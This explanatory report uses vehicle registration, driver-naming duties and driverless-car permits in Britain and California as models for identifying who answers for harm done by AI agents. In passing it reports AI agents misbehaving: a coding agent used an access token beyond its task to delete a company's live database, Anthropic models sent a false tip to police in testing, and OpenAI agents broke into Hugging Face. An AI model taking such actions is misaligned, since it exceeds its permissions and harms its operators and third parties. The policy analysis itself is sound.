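# Vehicle registration, firearm licensing and explosives permits as ways to identify who answers for an AI agent

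## Why it can be hard to find who answers for an AI agent

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task by taking actions itself, such as sending messages, buying goods or running code, rather than only answering questions as a chatbot does. When an agent does damage, the injured party needs the name of a person or company that can be held legally responsible. Governments faced the same problem earlier with cars, guns and explosives, and dealt with it through number plates, records that gun dealers must keep, and licenses and permits for people who handle dangerous things. Legislators in Estonia and the United States have now drafted bills that would register AI agents or the companies that provide them.

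Several parties may be involved with one AI agent. The developer trains the model the agent runs on. The operator is the person or company that runs the agent, and the user is the person it serves. For example, a travel agency might run a booking agent on a model rented from a developer, to find a customer a cheap flight. One company can also fill all three roles, as when a developer tests its own agents.

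An accident in April 2026 involved more parties still. Brinsa (2026), in *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi*, describes a Cursor coding agent working for PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses. The agent ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 model. It hit a credential problem in a test environment, found an access token for PocketOS's cloud provider in an unrelated file, and used the token to delete a storage volume that held the company's live database. Cursor's maker, Anthropic, the cloud provider and PocketOS could argue at length about their shares of the blame, but nobody had to search for them. PocketOS knew its suppliers, and a rental business that lost data would have known it was a PocketOS customer.

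Finding who answers for an agent is harder still for third parties, who usually see very little of it. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), warned in *Data protection and privacy risks* that an agent may misread its instructions or do something unexpected, and that third parties as well as the user may suffer loss. The owner of a website that an agent has broken into may find an internet address in the server logs, and perhaps an account name with a free email address. The internet address often belongs to a cloud company that rents out servers. That company knows who pays the bill, but it is unlikely to tell a stranger without a court order. Recognizing the model helps the owner little, since thousands of operators may run agents on the same one. If the model is open-weight, meaning that its developer has published its parameters so that anyone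 with suitable hardware can copy and run it, the developer may have no list of users.

### Which agent, which person, and who must pay

Asking who is responsible for an agent can be a question about attribution, identification or liability. Attribution means showing that a particular agent did a particular act. Identification means finding the person who answers for that agent. Liability concerns whether that person must pay or face punishment.

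A small incident from 2026 shows how much can depend on a company noticing what its AI has done and disclosing it. *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports Anthropic's disclosure that its models had sent a fake tip to police during testing. The tip went to a Philadelphia police site on unsolved murders, and the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...* (October 2026). The public account of which model had written the tip, and for whom, came from Anthropic. If Anthropic had not noticed the tip or had kept quiet, the police would have had one odd message and no obvious way to trace it to a company.

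### From the act to a legal duty

Vehicle registration exists partly for people in that position. Suppose a car knocks down a cyclist and drives away, and a witness writes down the plate. Five links lead from the collision to somebody who must answer for it:

1. The act: the car hits the cyclist.
2. A visible identifier: the witness can read the plate from outside the car, without the driver's help.
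3. A register entry: the police look up the plate number in the vehicle register.
4. A named person: the entry gives them the owner's name and address.
5. A legal duty: some rule obliges the owner, or the driver whom the owner names, to pay, to face a charge or at least to answer questions.

Attribution links a collision to a vehicle's plate. The police can then find the owner by tracing, which means following records from an identifier back to a person. The owner is an answerable person only if a final legal rule makes them one. An answerable person is someone the law requires to respond to a claim, a penalty or an official question.

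Any link between a vehicle and the person who answers for it can fail. The witness may misread the plate, or the driver may have fitted a false one. The owner may have sold the car without telling the registry. The registered name may belong to a straw registrant, a person or shell company that registers on behalf of someone who stays hidden. The owner may also have lent the car to a cousin, and whether the owner is then responsible depends on what the law demands of owners who were not driving.

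An AI agent that fills in a web form shows the site nothing like a number plate unless its operator chooses to identify it, and the site's owner generally has no register in which to look the operator up. A damaged car can still be inspected the next day, but an agent may run for a few minutes and leave no records except those on its operator's own machines. Attribution is harder still when agents deal with one another. The ICO notes that they may communicate, collaborate and possibly even collude, so the agent that takes the last, harmful step may be acting on a message from an agent with a different operator. Even a clear identifier on the last agent would then lead to only one of those operators.

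### Registration, licenses and permits

An identifier, such as a plate, serial number or agent code, is a number, mark or cryptographic key that singles out one thing. A register is a record that links identifiers to named persons, and an authority or another party can consult it. Registration is entry in a register, which the authority usually makes without checking whether the registrant is fit to own the thing. A license or permit is permission that an authority grants to a named person after a check and can refuse, suspend or revoke.

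A state will register a car to someone who drives badly, but it will not give that person a driver's license without a test. A licensing authority has to record whom it has licensed, so a license can help to identify people as well as screen them. Licensing costs more to run than registration and excludes some people altogether, so proposals for licensing in AI tend to focus on high-capability agents, meaning agents whose abilities or permissions could cause serious harm. The proposals differ on which agents meet that threshold.

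Both kinds of scheme need enforcement. Someone would have to notice unregistered agents, as police officers notice cars without plates. One option is a verification duty, which would legally require sellers, buyers or platforms to check registration before doing business.

A register also creates no liability by itself. An injured party can use it to identify the registrant, but has no claim against that person unless a separate rule imposes a duty on them. Legislators can make the registrant pay regardless of the circumstances, presume that the registrant is responsible until someone proves otherwise, or require the registrant only to say who was in control at the time.

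A regulator can know who is behind an AI tool and still have no case against them, as happened with Rytr, a company whose AI writing tool could generate fake consumer reviews. In 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which acts against unfair and deceptive business practices, imposed a consent order on Rytr. Andrew Ferguson, then a commissioner and now the FTC's chair, dissented. He argued that the law on unfair practices requires proof of substantial injury that consumers could not avoid, and that other people's possible misuse of a multipurpose tool did not prove such injury. Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC* reports that by the end of 2025 the FTC under Ferguson had vacated the order because it found that the original case did not meet the legal requirements. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) calls the resulting policy a "dual approach", in which the FTC does less about what AI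 products can do and keeps pursuing companies that make false claims about them.

The main US hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, requires intentional access to a computer. If an operator sets a harmless task and the agent breaks into a computer along the way, prosecutors may find nobody who intended the break-in. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, told a Senate hearing on rogue agents that hacking laws are poorly equipped to extend liability to what agents do. Gabriel Weil, who teaches law at the University of Houston, raised the possibility that an agent could do something that would be a crime if a person did it, "and yet no one could be liable under current law" (quoted in Stanciuc). In *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short*, Weil (2026) proposes three changes to make AI companies answer for their systems' conduct. Rossini (2026), in *When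 AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, also finds gaps, especially in the liability of model developers.

Stanciuc reports that a bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy would make a developer liable if it had not reasonably restricted its models' ability to hack. A draft by Representative Lori Trahan goes further and would make a developer liable for harm however careful it had been. Either rule would greatly help a plaintiff who already knows whose model did the damage, but a plaintiff with only an internet address would still have to find that out.

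### What regulators said in autumn 2026

The FTC and the ICO have both taken the position that existing law already covers companies that run agents. Ferguson explained the FTC's position at a Reuters event in Austin on September 25, 2026. As PYMNTS's *FTC Chair Says Companies Cannot Blame AI Agents for Their Actions* (2026) summed it up, a business that lets software act for it cannot blame the software. Ferguson compared agents to tools, saying that "if someone tells a tool to do something, and the tool does it," nobody would ask what to do about the tool. He objected to language that makes agents sound like people, which he sees as an attempt by companies to shield themselves. He also wanted the country to try its existing laws before writing new ones.

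The FTC began an investigation within days. A senior official said on September 30 that the agency would demand information and compel testimony from executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and METR, a research group that both developers had used to look into security incidents with their agents. The official said the matter had become more urgent after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and code. The Milwaukee Sun's *FTC probes AI labs over potential risks to consumers* describes the investigation as the first official US enforcement action to examine rogue agents. It also reports Ferguson's suggestion that developers who instruct agents in cybersecurity tests should be liable for the harm if those tests result in hacks. That would cover a developer's own experiments, but it is less clear how far it would help when a customer runs the agent. Legal experts told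 Bloomberg, in the report that Stanciuc relays, that US law has not settled whether the model's builder or the business that used it is responsible.

In a January report on agents, the ICO wrote that organizations remain responsible for the data protection compliance of the agents they develop, deploy or integrate into their systems. Part of the reasoning, according to JD Supra's *The Future Of Agentic AI And Its Data Protection Implications*, is that organizations can still control which actions an agent may take and which information it can reach. By October 8, when it returned to the subject, the ICO had made enquiries with OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute about recent tests and deployments of agents, according to Stan (2026), in *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents*. Richard Nevinson, the ICO's director of technology regulation,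 said that agents' autonomy "is not an excuse for poor compliance". The ICO also called for evidence on how organizations manage the risks. That call closed on November 20, and Poireault (2026), in *Major AI Firms Pledge Data Protection Changes Following ICO Push*, reports that the responses will inform new guidance and a statutory code of practice.

None of this amounted to a penalty. In the commentary *AI agents*, Neely (2026), an adviser on AI governance, stresses that the ICO had made enquiries and obtained commitments but had found nobody in breach. The ICO also acknowledges that it can be hard to decide which of several known companies is responsible. UK data protection law places duties on controllers, which decide why and how to process personal data, and on processors, which handle the data on a controller's behalf. The ICO wrote in its *Generative AI fifth call for evidence* that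 demonstrating compliance "hinges on the accurate allocation of responsibility" among such roles. Its January report lists, among the new risks from agents, the difficulty of working out which companies in an agent's supply chain are controllers and which are processors.

Both regulators start with a company they can already name. Ferguson refers to "someone" in his remark about tools, and the FTC could address its demands to Anthropic and OpenAI because their connection with the incidents was already public. Ferguson also said that "audit trails tell the real story", which Zweifel-Keegan takes to mean that companies will need unalterable logs of who authorized a task, what permissions they granted and what limits they enforced. Such logs could settle attribution very well, but the company that ran the agent holds them, and an investigator has to know which company that is before asking for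 them.

The White House's approach has the same starting point. In October its new Super Intelligence Force instructed AI companies to disclose incidents involving their models and to repair the damage, which works when firms notice what their agents have done and are willing to admit it. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress that the best guarantee of safety is that "the creators are liable for what they build and generate". Liability relies on lawsuits, and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield argues that these depend on some form of registration. Neely advises boards to name an accountable owner for every agent they deploy, without waiting for new law. A company that does so will know whom to ask when something goes wrong, but it will keep the name in its own files, where the website owner with an internet address and a free email account cannot look it up.

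## Vehicle registration plates

A vehicle registration plate shows an identifier that anyone can read, while the owner's name stays in a government file. The Paris police prefecture introduced plates on August 14, 1893, when it ordered motor vehicles to carry a metal plate with a number and the owner's name and address. In 1901, New York became the first US state to require registration. Owners made their own plates, marked with their initials, until the state switched to numbers two years later.

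Britain followed with the Motor Car Act 1903, and from January 1904 local councils registered cars and issued numbers. The Act also raised the speed limit to 20 miles an hour. A constable on foot could hardly stop a car at that speed, but he could use its number to find it afterwards. Drivers also needed a license, which they could buy without taking a test until Britain made the driving test compulsory in 1935.

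### The plate, the title and the registration

The plate is one of several records for a car, and they may not all lead to the same person. The manufacturer gives each vehicle a vehicle identification number (VIN), which stays with it for life and has had 17 characters in the United States since the 1981 model year. The state assigns the plate number, and in many US states a seller moves the plates to their next car. The title is the state's certificate of ownership, and it also shows whether a lender has a claim on the vehicle. Registration allows the vehicle on public roads, usually for a year or two at a time, and links the plate number to the VIN and to a name and address.

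An American who buys a car outright is usually named on both the title and the registration. If the car is leased, the leasing company holds the title, and the registration may be in the customer's name. Britain's register lists the registered keeper, the person responsible for taxing the vehicle and answering official letters about it. It does not record ownership, so a finance company can own a car for years without appearing in it, and the registration certificate carries a printed warning that it is not proof of ownership.

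A plate is useful only if it can be read. The American Association of Motor Vehicle Administrators (AAMVA) represents the agencies that issue plates in the United States and Canada, and its *License Plate Standard* (2023) sets out what makes a plate legible to people and automatic readers. It recommends characters at least 2.5 inches high and the full name of the state or province at the top, because a number is unique only within the place that issued it. Plates lose much of their reflectivity within seven years, so AAMVA recommends replacing them every seven to ten. It also recommends that agencies lock up plate materials and account for every batch, because a thief could use stolen sheeting to make convincing fakes.

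### From a camera image to a penalty notice

New York City's speed cameras show how an agency gets from a plate to a penalty. They operate under *Section 1180-B* (New York State Senate, 2025), a state law that applies to vehicles going more than ten miles an hour over the limit. If a car passes a Brooklyn school at 41 miles an hour, where the limit is 25, the camera records at least two images of its rear, each with the date, the time and the same stationary object. The city must try to avoid capturing the driver's face, so the evidence concerns only the car.

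A city technician inspects the images and swears to a certificate of what they show. The certificate is prima facie evidence, which means it proves the facts in it unless somebody disproves them. The city uses the plate number to get the owner's name and address from the motor vehicle agency, and mails a notice of liability within 14 business days, or 45 if the owner lives outside the state. The notice must include the images, the place and time, the plate number and instructions for contesting it. Ignoring the notice legally counts as an admission.

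A city that wants to fine a vehicle's owner has the name of the registrant, who may be someone else. US courts commonly treat registration as evidence of ownership, which the registrant can rebut, for example with a dated bill of sale. For camera penalties, New York goes further and defines "owner" to include the registrant as well as the titleholder, so the city doesn't have to investigate who paid for the vehicle.

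The owner is then liable if the driver had permission to use the car, and the law presumes permission. It is no answer that a brother-in-law was driving, if the owner had lent him the car. The owner can escape the penalty by showing that:

- the driver took the car without consent, or the owner had reported the car or its plates stolen before the violation and had not got them back;
- a court has already convicted the driver of the same speeding offense;
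- the camera was malfunctioning; or
- the owner is a leasing company that has filed with the city beforehand and names its customer within 37 days, in which case the customer takes the owner's place.

An owner who pays the penalty can sue the driver to recover it. The penalty is at most $50, plus $25 for a late response. It does not count as a conviction or go on the owner's driving record, and insurers may not use it. Several states separately make owners pay damages for crashes in cars they lent, and registration helps to enforce that rule.

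Car owners in Chicago went to a federal appeals court to challenge $90 fines for red-light violations that they said other people had committed. In *Pavreen Idris v. City of Chicago*, Chief Judge Easterbrook (2009) upheld the fines. A camera shows reliably which car ran the light but seldom who was driving. If owners could avoid the fine by blaming a friend or a child, the city would find it "essentially impossible" to prove otherwise. Owners who expect to pay also take more care about whom they lend to, and they can ask the driver for the money. Easterbrook accepted that the rule fits some families badly, such as a parent in California whose child has the car at college in Chicago, but he left it to legislators to decide how many exceptions are justified. The City of Chicago's *Red Light Camera Violation Defenses* still lists only a few defenses, including theft, a ticket that the driver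 has already received for the same violation, and use in a funeral procession.

Easterbrook decided only whether the US Constitution forbids such a fine, and he noted that Minnesota's courts had struck down a similar Minneapolis ordinance under state law. Florida's law is more lenient, because owners can avoid the fine by identifying the driver or completing an affidavit. Even so, a Broward County judge threw out a ticket in March 2026 and held that the law unconstitutionally shifts the burden of proof to owners, according to News4JAX's *A South Florida judge ruled against a red-light camera ticket law* (2026). The television station WFTV reports that the judge described camera cases as "quasi-criminal", so the government must prove beyond a reasonable doubt who was driving.

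Florida's more generous law may have fared worse because an owner who can escape liability by naming somebody else seems to be accused of driving. A Chicago owner pays for owning the car, whoever drove it. Other Florida counties have kept their cameras despite the ruling. Orange County's commissioners voted unanimously in June to keep theirs for ten more years, as Lindsay (2026) reports in *Orange County votes unanimously to keep red light cameras for 10 years*.

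### When police assume that the owner is driving

A police officer who looks up a plate learns the owner's name while the car is still on the road, and may want to stop the car because of who owns it. In *Kansas v. Glover* (2020), the U.S. Supreme Court decided when an officer may do so. On April 28, 2016, Deputy Mark Mehrer ran the plate of a 1995 Chevrolet pickup while on patrol in Douglas County, Kansas. State records showed that the truck belonged to Charles Glover Jr. and that his driver's license had been revoked. Mehrer had seen no traffic offense and did not try to identify the driver. He stopped the truck because he assumed Glover was driving it, and Glover was.

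Kansas charged Glover with driving as a habitual violator. Glover argued that the stop breached the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches and seizures. The Kansas Supreme Court agreed, finding that Mehrer had acted on "only a hunch". The US Supreme Court reversed by eight votes to one. Justice Clarence Thomas wrote that an officer may make such a stop when he "lacks information negating an inference that the owner is the driver". A brief stop needs only reasonable suspicion, which can fall well short of a 51% chance of being right. Thomas called the holding narrow. An officer who knows that the owner is in his mid-sixties and sees a driver in her mid-twenties would not have reasonable suspicion.

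Justice Elena Kagan agreed, but she found it far from obvious that somebody who has lost a license will keep driving. She was persuaded because Kansas revokes licenses mostly for bad or dangerous driving, so a revocation shows some readiness to break driving laws. According to SCOTUSblog's account of her opinion, an officer would not necessarily have had enough reason to stop the car if Glover's license had been suspended rather than revoked, or if Kansas revoked licenses over unpaid fees.

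Justice Sotomayor, the only dissenter in *Kansas v. Glover* (2020), thought the majority had reversed the burden of proof. The state has to justify a stop, and Mehrer had given no evidence about how often unlicensed owners drive in his county. Officers can often see a driver's rough age and sex from a distance, she wrote, but under the ruling they don't have to look. She also criticized the statistics in Thomas's opinion. He had cited a report that 75% of people with suspended or revoked licenses continue to drive, but that figure combines the two groups and doesn't show how many people with revoked licenses drive in Kansas. She was right about the figure, but the decision didn't depend on it, because Thomas had based it on common sense and used the studies only as support.

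The ruling allows an officer only to stop the vehicle and ask questions. Mehrer's guess justified stopping the truck to find out who was driving, but it did not prove Glover guilty of anything.

### Britain's duty to name the driver

Britain does not usually make the owner pay for a stranger's speeding. It requires the person who keeps the car to say who was driving, and then pursues the driver. Under section 172 of the *Road Traffic Act 1988*, when the police allege that a driver has committed one of a long list of offenses, from speeding up to manslaughter, "the person keeping the vehicle" must give whatever information they require about the driver's identity. Anybody else must hand over information that might identify the driver, if they have it. A written notice allows 28 days for the answer, and failing to answer is an offense in itself. (The question presumes that there was a driver,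 which driverless cars complicate.)

A keeper has a defense if he did not know who was driving and could not have found out "with reasonable diligence". A company must also show that it kept no record of who drove its vehicles and that keeping no record was reasonable. Its directors can also be guilty if they consented to the offense or caused it by neglect. These rules give companies a strong reason to keep a log of drivers. The FTC's chair wants companies that run AI agents to keep the same kind of record.

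A car's keeper is often its driver, so police using section 172 are often ordering a suspect to confess. Two motorists took that objection to the European Court of Human Rights. A camera had caught Gerard O'Halloran's car on the M11 motorway at 69 miles an hour, where a temporary limit of 40 applied. He admitted that he was driving, then tried to keep the admission out of his trial. The magistrates allowed it as evidence, convicted him of speeding, fined him £100 and put six penalty points on his license. Idris Francis, whose car a camera had recorded at 47 miles an hour in a 30 zone, invoked his right to silence and refused to say who was driving. He never stood trial for speeding, but an English court fined him £750 for the refusal and gave him three points.

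In *O'Halloran and Francis v. the United Kingdom* (2007), the European Court of Human Rights found by fifteen votes to two that the United Kingdom had not violated either man's right to a fair trial. The court had ruled against the government in every earlier case where the state had directly forced a suspect to supply information that might help convict him. It now held that such compulsion is not always unlawful, and it considered how the state applied the pressure, what safeguards existed and how the prosecution used the information.

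The Strasbourg court took much of its reasoning from an earlier British judgment by Lord Bingham. He wrote that everyone who owns or drives a car knows that they "subject themselves to a regulatory regime", which exists because cars, like shotguns, can cause grave injury. The court concluded that people who choose to keep cars have accepted some duties, including the duty to say who was driving. It also stressed how little the police may ask. Section 172 permits only the question of who was driving, and driving is not a crime. In an Irish case where the court had found a violation, the authorities had demanded a full account of the suspects' movements. Under section 172, the prosecution still had to prove the speeding, and a keeper who honestly could not find out who was driving had a defense.

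Judge Pavlovschi, dissenting, called the majority's approach "extremely dangerous". He accepted that a state may sometimes force people to answer, but pointed out that Canada does not let prosecutors use the answer against the person who gave it. His objection is strongest in the case of O'Halloran, whose compelled answer proved that he was the driver. The British government argued, in effect, that the alternatives were no more lenient. Spain, Belgium and France presume that the registered owner committed a minor traffic offense unless the owner shows otherwise.

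New York avoids this argument by not asking who drove. In return, its penalty has to stay small and cannot affect anybody's license, so a reckless driver whose parent pays the fine loses nothing. Britain can put points on the right person's license, but it has to compel somebody to name the driver first. Its penalty for silence has risen since the Strasbourg case. The law firm Irwin Mitchell, in *Failure To Provide Driver Information*, gives it as six points and a substantial fine. That makes silence a poor choice over an ordinary speeding ticket, but somebody protecting the driver in a fatal crash may still choose it.

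### Hidden plates, false plates and shell companies

All of these rules depend on a plate that leads to somebody, and in New York City many plates do not. According to the New York City Comptroller's *Comptroller Lander's Audit Finds Speed Cameras Reduce Speeding Crashes*, the speed-camera system rejected 1,076,182 incidents between January and June 2023. That was 22% of everything it captured, with 15.3% rejected for missing or temporary plates and 6.7% for covered plates. The Comptroller estimated that the city lost at least $108 million in revenue in a single year. That estimate is probably too high, because it is close to what the city would have collected if rejections had continued at the same rate and every one had become a $50 payment.

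Toll roads have a much lower rate. Streetsblog USA's *On Eve of Congestion Pricing Plate Scams at NYC Bridge Tolls* (2024) gives 2023 figures from the Metropolitan Transportation Authority (MTA), which runs bridges and tunnels in the same city. The MTA could not bill 1.3% of about 336 million crossings because of plate problems, up from 0.5% in 2019. Nearly 2 million of those unbilled crossings involved an obscured plate, 1.4 million involved a plate with no name or address on file, and almost 1 million involved a temporary or fraudulent plate.

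The toll figure covers everyone who crosses a bridge, while the camera figure covers only drivers caught speeding by a camera. Drivers who hide their plates are likely to be overrepresented in the second group, since a hidden plate lets them speed without being fined. A register can therefore work for nearly all motorists and still fail for a large share of those the police most want to find.

A cloned plate is worse than a missing one, because it leads to the wrong person. Somebody copies the number of a similar car, and the notices go to that car's owner. New York's defense for stolen plates does not really fit, because nobody has taken the owner's plate. The owner has to show that the car in the picture is a different one, perhaps by pointing to a dent or a missing roof rack. City Council investigators looked for mismatches on streets known for out-of-state plates. Streetsblog NYC's *Ghosting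 Drivers With Ghost Plates Are Speeding Through New York City Streets* (2025) reports that nearly one-fifth of the 768 out-of-state vehicles they checked had plates that belonged to another vehicle or to none. The investigators chose streets where they expected to find such plates, so the citywide share is surely lower.

Temporary tags cause a different problem. A dealer attaches one to a newly sold car until the permanent plates arrive. New York's cameras can read them, but the city cannot send a ticket because the states that issue the tags do not give it access to the registration data, according to Streetsblog NYC's *DOT Re-Ups With Speed Camera Operator But Temp Tags Are Still Unticketable* (2026). Even a genuine tag does not let an authority identify the car's owner if that authority cannot consult the register.

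Texas had trouble controlling who could issue paper tags. Dealers printed them through a state website, and swindlers who had obtained dealer licenses under false names, or got hold of a real dealer's login, printed and sold hundreds of thousands of genuine-looking tags. The number on such a tag was in the state's system, but the name recorded with it could be invented. In 2023 the legislature voted to end the paper tags, and since July 1, 2025, Texas dealers have fitted metal plates when they sell a car. Metal plates are harder to make at home, but dealers now keep a stock of real ones, which thieves can steal.

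Registering a car through a Montana company needs no forgery and is often legal in Montana. The state has no general sales tax, so owners of expensive cars in other states set up a limited liability company there to buy and register the car. Most do it to save money, and their home states may treat it as tax evasion. It also makes the company a straw registrant. A victim in Los Angeles who traces the plate finds a company with a meaningless name, at the address of a Montana agent who has set up hundreds like it. The agent probably knows who the customer is, but may not tell without a subpoena. In March 2025 the US Treasury exempted domestic companies from a rule that would have required them to report their real owners to the federal government, so investigators cannot count on finding the owner's name in federal records either.

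Enforcement on the street has helped somewhat. The MTA (2025) counted 5,343 vehicles towed in 100 joint operations that began in March 2024, for suspended registrations as well as bad plates, and said that unbillable tolls from "ghost plates" had fallen by 20%. Figures that Newsday (2025) obtained from the MTA show less improvement. Unbillable crossings of all kinds fell by about 0.1% in 2024, to 4.98 million, and those due to obstructed plates fell by 3.9%. The MTA's *Policy Brief Urgent Need Toll Enforcement and Albany's Role* reports that the legislature has also raised the penalties for covering a plate and targeted online sales of plate-blocking products. Towing works even on a car that nobody can trace, because an officer who finds it parked can take it away and wait for somebody to claim it.

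### Who may look up a plate

Anyone may read a plate, but US law restricts who can use it to look up the owner's name. In 1989 an obsessed fan murdered the actress Rebecca Schaeffer at her door in Los Angeles, after a private investigator got her address from California's motor vehicle records. Congress passed the Driver's Privacy Protection Act in 1994. It bars state motor vehicle agencies from disclosing personal information in their records, such as names, home addresses and telephone numbers, except for purposes the Act lists.

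Police, courts and other government agencies may use the records in their work. So may insurers investigating claims, toll operators, manufacturers recalling a defective model, and towing companies that have to tell an owner where the car is. Licensed private investigators may obtain the records only for one of the listed purposes. The exception that matters most to an injured person covers legal proceedings, including "investigation in anticipation of litigation". In *Maracich v. Spears* (2013), the Supreme Court held that lawyers could not use this exception to collect the names of car buyers whom they hoped to sign up as clients. People can sue anyone who obtains or uses their data for a forbidden purpose, and a court may award them at least $2,500 even if they cannot prove a larger loss.

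The Act permits disclosure for most of these purposes but does not require it, so a state can be stricter. Britain has a looser test. Its licensing agency can release a keeper's details to anyone who shows "reasonable cause", and private parking companies use these details to send parking charges to keepers.

In the United States, a cyclist knocked down by a driver can give the plate number to the police, her insurer or a lawyer preparing a claim, and one of them can get the registrant's details. She cannot look up the name herself on a public website. The registrant is the first person to ask about the accident, but may not have been there. The name may be that of the driver's mother, a rental company, or a man two states away whose plate somebody copied.

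## Driverless cars and drones

New York's camera penalties fall on a car's owner, so they work just as well when nobody is driving. British police ask the car's keeper to name the driver, which the keeper of a driverless taxi can't do. Police can still trace the plate to the taxi's owner, but that may be a leasing company that had nothing to do with the software. Britain and California have responded by requiring a company to accept responsibility before the car goes into service.

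### Britain's self-driving entities and licensed operators

The UK Parliament passed the *Automated Vehicles Act* in May 2024. It lets the government authorize a vehicle, or a whole type of vehicle, that can travel safely and legally with nobody controlling it or watching the road. Every authorized vehicle must have an authorized self-driving entity, which will usually be the manufacturer or the software developer. This company must be of good repute and in good financial standing, and must make sure that the vehicle continues to meet the standard for self-driving. The government must record the company's identity in a public register, and an authorization takes effect only once it is entered there.

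Some vehicles will still have a "user-in-charge", a person who could take control but is not driving. If the car speeds or runs a red light while driving itself, that person commits no offense. This immunity ends if the car has signaled the person to take over and the time allowed has run out. It also doesn't cover unpaid tolls or tampering with the equipment to make the car drive itself where it shouldn't.

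When no such person is aboard, a licensed operator must oversee the journey and is responsible for detecting and responding to problems on the way. The UK government's *Statement of Safety Principles Call for Evidence* adds that the operator must keep the vehicle roadworthy and deal with breakdowns. The self-driving entity answers for a driverless taxi that misreads a traffic light, while the operator answers for one that stalls in a tunnel and gets no response for an hour.

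Traffic offenses normally need an offender, so the Act uses an imaginary driver. A vehicle commits a "traffic infraction" if it does anything that would be an offense, or would incur a penalty charge, if a person were in control. The government must assume that nobody can prove anything about the imaginary driver's state of mind. It therefore doesn't have to find someone who intended the infraction, which US prosecutors have difficulty doing when an AI agent breaks into a computer.

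After an infraction, the government can order the self-driving entity to change how its vehicles behave, pay a penalty, or compensate road users for loss, damage, inconvenience or annoyance. Anyone awarded compensation can recover it from the entity as a debt. If the operator's breach of its own duties wholly caused the infraction, the government can take action against the operator instead of the entity.

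Each of these companies must give the government a postal address and an electronic one so that officials can reach it. The government may treat a notice sent there as received. It may also require a company to nominate an individual who is responsible for the information it supplies. If the company then withholds or falsifies safety information, the nominated person also commits the offense, unless they took all reasonable precautions to prevent it. The maximum sentence is five years in prison.

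Using a driverless vehicle without authorization and licensed oversight will also be a crime, with a maximum sentence of life imprisonment if the vehicle kills somebody. Police will be able to seize a vehicle to identify its owner, self-driving entity or operator. They may need that power because two companies could oversee the same taxi on different days, and the plate doesn't show which operator was responsible for a particular journey.

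Almost none of this is in force. The text of the Act as of June 12, 2026 marks all of Part 1, which covers self-driving entities, operators and the register, as not yet in force. The government cannot authorize any vehicle until Parliament has approved a statement of safety principles. The government published a draft in *Automated vehicles* (2026) on June 17, and the consultation closed on September 9. The law firm CMS, in *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*, expects full implementation in the second half of 2027.

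The government has been able to grant permits for automated passenger services since May 15, 2026, under regulations that the minister Simon Lightwood announced in *Automated passenger services permitting scheme* (2026). A taxi-like service also needs the consent of the local licensing authority, which in London is Transport for London. If the authority does not answer within six weeks, it counts as having consented. The sanctions for breaking permit conditions were still not in force in June.

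Companies had been slow to use the permits. Popa's *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat* (2026) reports that the city's first robotaxis, which the British company Wayve supplies to Uber, instead ran as ordinary private hire cars with a human in the driver's seat. In October the London Assembly Transport Committee's *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026) found that nobody had yet launched a fully driverless passenger service in Europe. Britain has the most carefully worked-out rules on who is responsible in place of the driver, but no injured person has yet tried to use them.

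### California's permits and the Waymo freeway bar

California has had driverless taxis for years. In September 2025, police in San Bruno stopped a robotaxi that had made an illegal U-turn in front of them. It belonged to Waymo, the driverless car company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet. The officers knew whose car it was, but it had no driver to ticket, and state law gave them no way to ticket the company.

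The state controls these companies through permits from its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV). A manufacturer first tests its cars with a safety driver, then tests them without one, and finally applies to deploy them. Under rules that the DMV approved on April 28, 2026, ordinary cars must complete 50,000 miles in each testing phase and heavy trucks 500,000, as Fredly (2026) reports in *California Approves Rules Allowing Automakers to Test, Deploy Heavy-Duty Autonomous Vehicles*. A deployment permit lets the company sell its service to the public, but commercial passenger service also needs authorization from the state's utilities commission, as the California DMV (2021) noted when it issued Waymo's permit. California counts a company that fits self-driving technology to another firm's cars as a manufacturer, so Waymo holds the permit for the Jaguars it has converted.

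A state law, AB 1777, closed the gap that the San Bruno officers had run into. Since July 1, 2026, an officer who sees a driverless car break a traffic rule has been able to issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" to the manufacturer. The law attaches no fine to the notice, but the DMV can consider violations when it decides whether to restrict or suspend a permit.

Emergency officials can also send the manufacturer an electronic order to keep its cars out of an area, such as the streets around a fire. California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited* reports that the fleet has two minutes to respond. Cars already inside must leave, according to the Sierra Daily News, and a company whose cars do not comply may have its permit restricted or suspended.

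On November 11 the DMV barred Waymo from California's freeways, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety". Three Waymo cars had driven into a construction closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame, and another had tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that the DMV acted because cars kept entering work zones despite earlier corrective measures. Waymo replied that the incidents near the construction site had involved no injuries or collisions. The restriction covered the company's driverless testing permit as well as its deployment permit, according to MyNewsLA's *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026). Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* reports that Waymo then also stopped freeway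 rides in its other markets, where California has no authority.

The DMV did not have to trace the company, because it already had its name, its address and a document that it could amend. Amending that document restricted every Waymo car in California at once, including those that had never entered a work zone, whereas suspending a motorist's license restricts only that driver. The broader restriction is reasonable when the whole fleet runs on much the same software, because any of the cars might make the same mistake.

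A permit doesn't guarantee that the regulator will learn what happened in a crash. In October 2023 a driverless car run by Cruise hit a pedestrian whom another car had knocked into its path, and dragged her about 20 feet as it pulled over. The DMV suspended Cruise's permits three weeks later and accused the company of initially showing officials a video that left out the dragging. Cruise disputed this at the time, but later admitted in a federal criminal case that it had filed a false report. The DMV knew which company was responsible for the car, but depended on that company's recordings to find out what the car had done.

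### Titles, registrations and marking lamps

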